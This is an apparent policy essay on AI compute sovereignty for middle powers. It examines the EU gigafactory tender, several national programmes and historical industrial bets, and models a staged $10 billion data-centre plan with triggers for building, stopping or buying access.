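Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that public money guarantees private operators part of their revenue without solving Europe's dependence on American companies. A gigafactory must find customers for the rest of its capacity, and the tender allows the biggest cloud companies to be among its main customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent much of the new space in European data centres because contracts with them help operators recover their investment faster. The EU could therefore help finance more capacity for the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce.

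Open Future, a European think tank, also questions building very large sites. Building them before the demand exists assumes that European researchers and companies will want AI that needs sites of that size, and encourages them to develop that kind of AI.

The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband had anticipated part of the problem. In March 2026, it and an allied academy asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant or controlling position (KI Bundesverband, 2026).

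The tender's rules address some of this. Each consortium's coordinator must be based in the EU and controlled by EU states, companies or citizens. European law must apply to the site, and staff inside the EU must perform its critical operations. A public body must approve major ownership changes and any access by foreign users who might threaten European interests. Operators must screen everyone who uses the chips, including the customers of a cloud company that rents part of the site. Within four years of opening, each site should run on European-controlled software.

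But the tender exempts services that large customers provide from the general sovereignty conditions. An American cloud company could rent a third of a gigafactory, run its own software there and sell the service to European hospitals. The hospitals would then depend on that company much as they do today.

EuroHPC JU justifies accepting such customers by saying that someone has to pay for the sites. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it calls the public purchase an "anchor" that reduces investors' risk, and expects it to attract more than €20 billion of private money. Bidders that start with a few big customers must show how they will add more European ones over time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity".

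The objection is strongest in normal times, when American companies could take much of the benefit. If Washington ordered those companies to stop serving Europe, the rules on ownership would help, because a European operator would still run the buildings that house the chips and could rent the chips to someone else. It would need to do so quickly, since it would have lost some of its biggest customers while still owing money for the equipment.

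Another, less discussed weakness is that if a public laboratory needs a large part of a gigafactory at once to train a model, the operator only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis" and "to the extent possible". Governments may therefore own a guaranteed number of chip-hours but struggle to get enough of them at once for the kind of project Commission President von der Leyen had in mind when she promised a European AI.

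The chips will remain American for now. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The tender encourages European chips in phase 2 but lets bidders judge whether those chips are good enough.

### Smaller machines and larger promises

Britain has the clearest record of turning a commitment into a working supercomputer. The government chose Bristol as the site for Isambard-AI in September 2023, and the full machine was running in July 2025. It cost £225 million, or about £41,000 for each of its 5,448 chips. In August 2024 a new government shelved plans for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived them ten months later with a budget of up to £750 million. It also promised to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. That would be slower than growth in the world's total, which at 2.5-fold a year would increase almost a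 hundredfold in the five years from 2025.

Chatham House notes that Britain's plan combines publicly controlled computing, private data centres in Britain and computing abroad through partners. This fits the think tank's conclusion that a fully home-grown British system isn't realistic.

France's programme depends much more on foreign money. The largest pledge in its €109 billion total came from the UAE, which offered €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt. The French government can attract such projects with its nuclear electricity, but an Emirati investor would own much of what is built. France also hosts Alice Recoque, one of Europe's two most powerful public supercomputers, which EuroHPC JU listed among its deployed machines in July 2026.

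India subsidises users instead of building a national machine. Private companies own the chips and offer them through a government scheme, which brought the price down to less than a dollar per chip-hour in 2025, well below the $2.74 for an H100 on the open market in October 2026. The scheme quickly gave start-ups and universities access to chips, and the government can stop paying for any that nobody uses. But the government doesn't own the chips, and those in different companies' data centres can't easily be used together.

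Japan has long run public computers for AI researchers, including ABCI 3.0, the third in its series. Most of the ¥10 trillion in Japan's newer plan will support chips as well as AI, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI computing the country will have. Canada's C$2 billion also covers several things, including a public supercomputer, private data centres and help for companies buying computing time. Most of that was still only planned in 2025.

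South Korea's aims are the most ambitious of these six. Chatham House reports that the government wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Its first steps, however, depended heavily on Nvidia, which agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If all of them arrived, the country would have far more computing power than before, and Korean companies would own and operate most of it, but the country would still need Nvidia for replacements.

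### Three earlier bets

All of these AI programmes are too new to show whether they were worth the money, but some earlier government attempts to enter an advanced industry are old enough to judge.

#### South Korean memory chips

Samsung entered the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip, in 1983. American companies had invented the product, and Japanese ones were taking over the market. Samsung licensed a design from Micron, a small American company that needed cash, and the South Korean government helped with cheap credit and joint research. When prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, Samsung lost money but kept building factories. In 1986 a trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed prices up again. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

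This is the best historical case for a late investment, and South Korea still benefits from it. The country's share of high-bandwidth memory gives it more influence over AI than any data centre on its territory does.

South Korea's route into memory chips is a better guide for a country that wants to make a component of AI systems than for one that wants to build a frontier model. Samsung could sell to any computer maker, because one company's memory chips could replace another's. It could also see years ahead what it had to make next, because a new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years. A national AI laboratory would have to catch up with products that change every few months. The United States also welcomed a rival to Japan, whereas it might try to stop an ally from copying its best AI models.

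#### Airbus

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, when American companies made most of the world's airliners. Its first aircraft entered service in 1974 and sold poorly for several years. Governments lent Airbus money for new models, to be repaid out of sales. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, so it took a coalition of middle powers 33 years to catch up with an American industry.

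Airbus depended on American suppliers from the start, as a European AI laboratory would. Its first aircraft flew with General Electric engines. In 2019, after a long dispute over loans to Airbus, the United States retaliated with tariffs on $7.5 billion worth of European goods a year.

Airbus had more time to recover its costs than an AI laboratory would have. Airlines still buy updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, so each design can earn back its cost over decades, while Leicht allows three months for a frontier model. Airlines also wanted a second manufacturer to keep Boeing's prices down, whereas buyers of AI already have several suppliers, including free ones. The governments behind Airbus shared the work and kept paying through years of poor sales, and those behind an allied AI project would have to do the same.

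#### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. It spent about ¥54 billion, some $400 million at the time. The researchers expected AI to work by logical deduction from stored facts and rules, so they designed machines with many processors to make these deductions in parallel.

The machines built by Japan's project worked, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon ran the same programs well enough at a lower price, and AI later advanced mainly through learning from data. In 1992 the project gave its software away. The spending had trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists but had not created a new industry.

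The project was early and committed to one technical approach before anyone knew which would succeed. Most national programmes today carry less of this risk because they buy chips that can run almost any current model, for a technology that already has more than a billion users. A programme that designs its own AI chips is closer to the Japanese case. Its designers have to guess several years ahead what hardware models will need, and it competes with Nvidia, whose next chip may be better and cheaper by the time the national one is ready.

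## When a late investment still buys a useful position

Timing alone does not decide whether a technology investment succeeds. Samsung entered the memory-chip market late and led it ten years later, while Japan's Fifth Generation project started early and created no industry. Whether a late investment in AI is worthwhile depends on what the country wants AI for. A country has a useful position if it can get the AI capability it needs for its stated purposes, and can keep it if a foreign supplier refuses to sell. A ministry that translates documents with a downloaded model on its own chips meets both conditions. A cyber-defence team that relies on a single restricted American model meets only the first, because it could suddenly lose access.

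A government can check its position by listing the AI services it uses and working out which would still run the day after access was cut off. The answer depends on whether a company or its government makes that decision. Contracts with two American companies protect a country if one raises its prices, but not if the US government orders both to stop serving it.

### Five positions

| Position | What it is good for | What remains after a refusal | How late it can start |
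|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with several suppliers | Public services and ordinary business | Other suppliers, and downloaded models if the country has chips | Within months of needing AI, while suppliers are selling |
| Strong adopter | Higher productivity and better public services | Trained staff, usable data and reformed offices, with a weaker model | Any year, but results take several years |
| Host with bargaining power | Priority access to models, and some income | The site and its power, but the chips only if the country controls them | Two to four years before it needs the leverage |
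| Maker of a needed input | Income, and influence over suppliers | The factories, and the ability to refuse in return | About ten years ahead, or less if it extends an existing industry |
| Builder near the frontier | Security work that needs the best model | Its own model, on ageing chips | At once, if at all |

Buying is the option a country can leave until last, because it mainly takes contracts. Buyers also have alternatives when a company restricts access to its model. ORF Middle East notes that in April 2026, the same month Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights and a licence that allows almost any use. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

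A buyer that begins with one supplier will find it harder each year to leave. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that data builds up inside the supplier's system, staff learn skills specific to it, and governments become reluctant to disrupt a working service. The first contract should therefore guarantee that the buyer can move its data and software elsewhere.

Washington may also object to a mix of suppliers. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters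 could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

A host has bargaining power only while computing is scarce. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht argues that building computing capacity doesn't amount to a national AI strategy. A reader asked what was wrong with renting it out at a profit, and Leicht replied that middle powers would be competing with countries that have cheaper energy, easier regulation or much larger scale. The chip shortage of 2026 supports the reader's point, since even old chips rent for high prices. But a site approved today would open between 2028 and 2030, and its income would depend mostly on demand at that time. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5 percent, while building in the UAE instead of the United States raises it by only 3.5 percent.

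Becoming the maker of an input that others need usually takes the longest. Chatham House recommends that countries with industrial strengths concentrate on one segment of the supply chain until others can't do without them. Japan is trying this with Noetra, a project that develops AI models for robots and other machines and is backed by 44 companies and organisations. It plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robotics around 2030.

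Even that may be late, because China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to compete with China on price, and to focus on hospitals, electricity grids, railways and other systems whose operators may reject Chinese equipment however cheap it is. Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. If the United States refused to supply them, that could stop Noetra's training runs, though Japan would keep its factories and the data from them.

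Delay makes it more expensive for a country to build models near the frontier, and Leicht thinks a model that falls just short is worth little. A country that follows by copying American models would have nothing to copy if the United States restricted access to its best ones, and importing them would be cheaper if it didn't. guywj worries that such reasoning becomes a case for doing nothing. The reasoning also overlooks partial restrictions, since a follower's own model would be useful if access closed for a year or only for certain uses.

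### Adoption as a strategy

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working bureaucracies and industries to improve, and they needn't spend their money competing to build models, a race they would lose.

The executive summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, leaves four questions open: how to guarantee access to imported models, how to reshape the public sector, which bottleneck in the world economy to occupy, and how to support citizens as income moves from wages to capital and to the countries that build AI. The last is a serious limit on the strategy, because a country could use AI very well and still pay a growing share of the gains to foreign suppliers.

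#### How good does the AI have to be?

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries need access to the best models. Companies with weaker AI could lose customers to foreign rivals with stronger AI. A government could fall behind as people use AI to produce more regulatory filings and legal challenges than its officials can handle.

WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues instead that for most uses, from manufacturing to shipping, a model close to the best available is good enough if organisations make it part of their daily work. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge adds that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum contest, but that it is misleading to think of countries in the same way.

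Both views are right about some uses, because only some uses require better models as other people's models improve. A country can therefore use cheaper models for most purposes, and its government can focus on securing the best models for uses where it faces an opponent.

#### Buying AI so that it can be replaced

Countries now import AI mainly by downloading open models, paying for metered access to closed ones, and buying subscriptions. Leicht considers all three unreliable. Open models are usually a generation behind, and their developers may stop releasing them. Metered access and subscriptions depend on terms set by young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with several developers. These would cover government use and set minimum terms for the country's businesses.

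He also recommends independent "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to an organisation's files, rules and tools. If a ministry controls this software, it can switch models without rebuilding everything else. Similarly, a country that hosts data centres should prefer chips that can run many developers' models. A developer might prefer to install its own chips because they would tie the customer to that developer.

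#### Changing the organisations that use it

Labor policy has to change as well. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* recommends Danish "flexicurity", in which companies can dismiss workers easily while the state retrains those workers and pays them generous but temporary unemployment benefits. A reform like this takes years to pass and longer to take effect, so a government that waits for better models before starting it will be late in using them.

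Governments can also speed up adoption through what they buy. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on services, works and supplies, 200 times the public money planned for the gigafactories. Brookings proposes that governments commit part of such spending in advance, so that AI suppliers can borrow against guaranteed revenue. Suppliers would also get data from real use, which they need to improve industrial AI.

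Governments may use this spending to keep a weak national champion alive. Leicht warns that offices and companies forced to use a poor domestic model will lose to rivals that aren't. A champion that falls behind slowly is especially harmful, because ministers who have paid for it keep hearing that things are going well and put off other plans. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later opened them to competition, but Leicht points out that such economies were growing faster than the rest of the world, which he doesn't expect of ageing middle powers today.

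#### The buyer remains exposed

The more a country adopts AI, the more it can lose if its access is cut off, because an office that has retrained its staff and rewritten its procedures around a model can't return to its old methods in a week.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to become selective even without a dispute. American security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, most of them American companies, and then other firms that had passed security checks. Everyone else would use it through limited products, with unrestricted access only once the next model was going through the same stages. Some of this has happened. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht reports that a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model in spring 2026, and describes an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access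 to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release.

Commercial pressure makes a permanent ban on foreign customers unlikely. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the boom in data centres assumes a worldwide market, and that nobody is building $100 billion sites to serve 100 approved companies. A delay of several months is still possible, because foreign customers would still pay in the end.

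A fallback can reduce the damage from a cut-off. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 million a year to a government office when it runs on the best model, and $70 million when it runs on a downloaded one. A three-month cut-off costs the office $25 million if it has no fallback, and $7.5 million if it can switch at once. The fallback therefore saves $17.5 million per cut-off. If the office expects one such cut-off every four years, it should be willing to pay up to about $4.4 million a year for the fallback. It should also run the service on the fallback for a few days each year to test whether the switch works.

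Where a weaker model is worth almost nothing, as in network defence, adoption gives a country a useful position only if the country also has bargaining power or a model of its own.

### What has to hold for delay to work

A government that waits in order to keep its options open is relying on several conditions.

| Condition | Positions that require it | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
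| The target is fixed | Buyer and adopter, if they wait for lower prices | Results get worse although the model hasn't changed |
| Access stays open | Buyer, adopter and builder; also a host that needs imported chips | New models arrive over three months after their American release, or suppliers cancel chip orders |
| The lag stays short | Buyer and adopter with open models as their fallback | The best downloadable model is over 12 months behind on private tests, twice in a row |
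| No lead becomes decisive first | All five, and above all the builder | Outside evaluators find that labs' private models are far ahead of those on sale, and the gap keeps growing |
| Slow inputs were begun early | Host, maker and builder; adopter for data and staff | The grid connection or the trained staff will arrive after the chips |
| The country holds something others need | Host and maker; builder, to protect its chip supply | Customers pay for a second source, or companies sign for sites elsewhere |

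The thresholds of three and 12 months are a matter of judgement, and a country with urgent security needs would set them lower.

A tax office can test whether its target is fixed by leaving its fraud-detection model unchanged for six months. If auditors find that the model misses more fraud than before, fraudsters are getting better at avoiding detection, and the office needs to keep improving its model.

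Countries can start securing many of the slow inputs at little cost. Large transformers, which grids need to connect new sites, take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, France has found twelve data-centre sites with land permits already complete, and four near power stations that can connect to the grid almost immediately.

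A country also needs something to offer. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, explains that AI companies may not bother to sell their full range of products in a country that lacks profitable industries to use them. He would have countries with stronger assets, such as lithography and memory, threaten to withhold them if Washington blocked chips for an allied AI project. Brookings advises against using these assets to apply pressure and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides without threats. That is less risky, but it depends on American officials caring about the dependence without being reminded of it.

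A decisive lead is hard for outsiders to foresee, because most of the evidence is inside the leading laboratories. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, includes a scenario in which middle powers can never catch up. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving fastest. They would then use that leverage to insist that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. They would have to make that agreement before the lead became decisive, because the leader would have little reason to agree afterwards.

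### A country with $10 billion

Leicht's figures for an allied AI project work out to about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a country with $10 billion can build a 200-megawatt data centre with about 100,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of such a site. At 75 percent, the country would spend $7.5 billion on equipment and $2.5 billion on land, buildings, power and cooling.

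In this example the country builds at Britain's pace, with 34 months from approval to the first chips. It can choose between three plans:

- **All now.** It approves the site and orders everything in December 2026. The chips arrive last, as they usually do, and start running in October 2029.
- **All in three years.** It keeps its money until December 2029 and then approves the site, which opens in October 2032.
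- **A tenth now.** It spends $1 billion over the first three years. About $400 million buys a cluster of 4,000 chips in an existing building, $350 million goes on sites, permits and a grid connection, and $250 million pays for staff and trials in ministries. The other $9 billion waits for set triggers.

If construction takes 18 months, about as long as the first 500 megawatts at New Carlisle, the country on the third plan can decide in April 2028 and still open in October 2029. It sets these triggers in advance:

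- **Build.** If the small cluster has been at least 70 percent busy for six months by April 2028, on work that ministries have tested, construction begins. If it has been between 36 and 70 percent busy, the country builds half the site.
- **Stop.** If the cluster has been less than 36 percent busy, roughly the level below which it was better to wait a year for cheaper chips, the country gives up the grid connection and keeps the rest of the money.
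- **Buy chips early.** If Washington starts to require licences for the country or a close neighbour, or if chip deliveries are more than three months late, it buys as many chips as it can and stores those it can't yet run.
- **Buy access instead.** If downloadable models fall more than 12 months behind while closed ones remain on sale, it moves money from chips to long contracts with several developers.

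The table follows each plan through three possible futures.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress, open access | Fast progress, closing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All now | A large site with too little to do | 200 megawatts from October 2029 | An unfinished building and few or no chips |
| All in three years | $10 billion still unspent | Rented computing until October 2032 | $10 billion, but no site and no chips |
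| A tenth now | 4,000 chips and about $9 billion unspent | Nearly 200 megawatts from October 2029 | 4,000 chips, or about 49,000 with enough warning |

#### If progress is slow

If models improve little and ministries find few good uses for them, a country that committed everything at the start will have far more chips than it needs. If it resold the equipment for half of what it paid, it would lose $3.75 billion, plus whatever it couldn't recover on the building. Waiting three years is cheapest in this case. The third plan costs up to $1 billion more than waiting, but it gives the country a small cluster and staff who know what AI can and can't do for them.

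#### If progress is fast and access stays open

The sites open at the same time under the first and third plans if ministers following the third plan meet the April deadline. By then, their offices have also had time to practise on the small cluster.

The country that waited until 2032 has to rent computing for three more years. A new 200-megawatt site would earn almost $400 million a month on the assumptions of Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even at half that rate, three years of computing would be worth $7.2 billion. But the later site would have better chips. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, a dollar spent in 2032 will buy 3.3 times as much computing as one spent in 2029. Waiting could still suit a country with little use for the chips before then, but not one whose hospitals and companies would have used them heavily.

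#### If progress is fast and access closes

Suppose the United States stops selling chips to a country at the end of 2028 and keeps the best models for American customers. If that country ordered everything in 2026, its first delivery is still ten months away. Its signed contract may not help, as Dell's and Supermicro's customers in Southeast Asia reportedly found in November 2026.

The country on the third plan has at least its 4,000 chips. If those are B200s, it could run open-weight models for its most important services, or repeat the final training of DeepSeek V3 in about 13 days. If licensing trouble in early 2028 set off the third trigger and suppliers delivered half of the remaining order in time, the country would have about 45,000 more chips. A country on the first plan could respond to the same warning by asking for early delivery, and might do better because it already had a place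 in the queue.

Washington may also cut off supply without warning, as with Fable 5. To protect itself, the country would have to take delivery of all its chips in 2027 and store most of them until the building was ready. After two years in storage, $7.5 billion of equipment would do only as much as $3.4 billion of new equipment, so this protection would cost about $4.1 billion. If having the chips during a cut-off were worth $20 billion to the country, storing them would make sense only if the country thought the chance of an unannounced cut-off was above about 20 percent.

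#### Keeping to the triggers

The third plan also has practical problems, since grid operators may not want to reserve 200 megawatts for a site that might never exist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that developers drop about two-thirds of data-centre requests when they have to pay. They recommend fees and stricter checks to clear speculative requests from the queue, so the government should expect to pay for its place too.

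It also has to act when a trigger is met. A finance minister can always find a reason to wait another six months, and each delay pushes back the opening date. Parliament could approve the $9 billion in advance and have an independent auditor publish quarterly figures on the cluster's use. Ministers could still decide not to build, but they would have to explain why in public before the April deadline.
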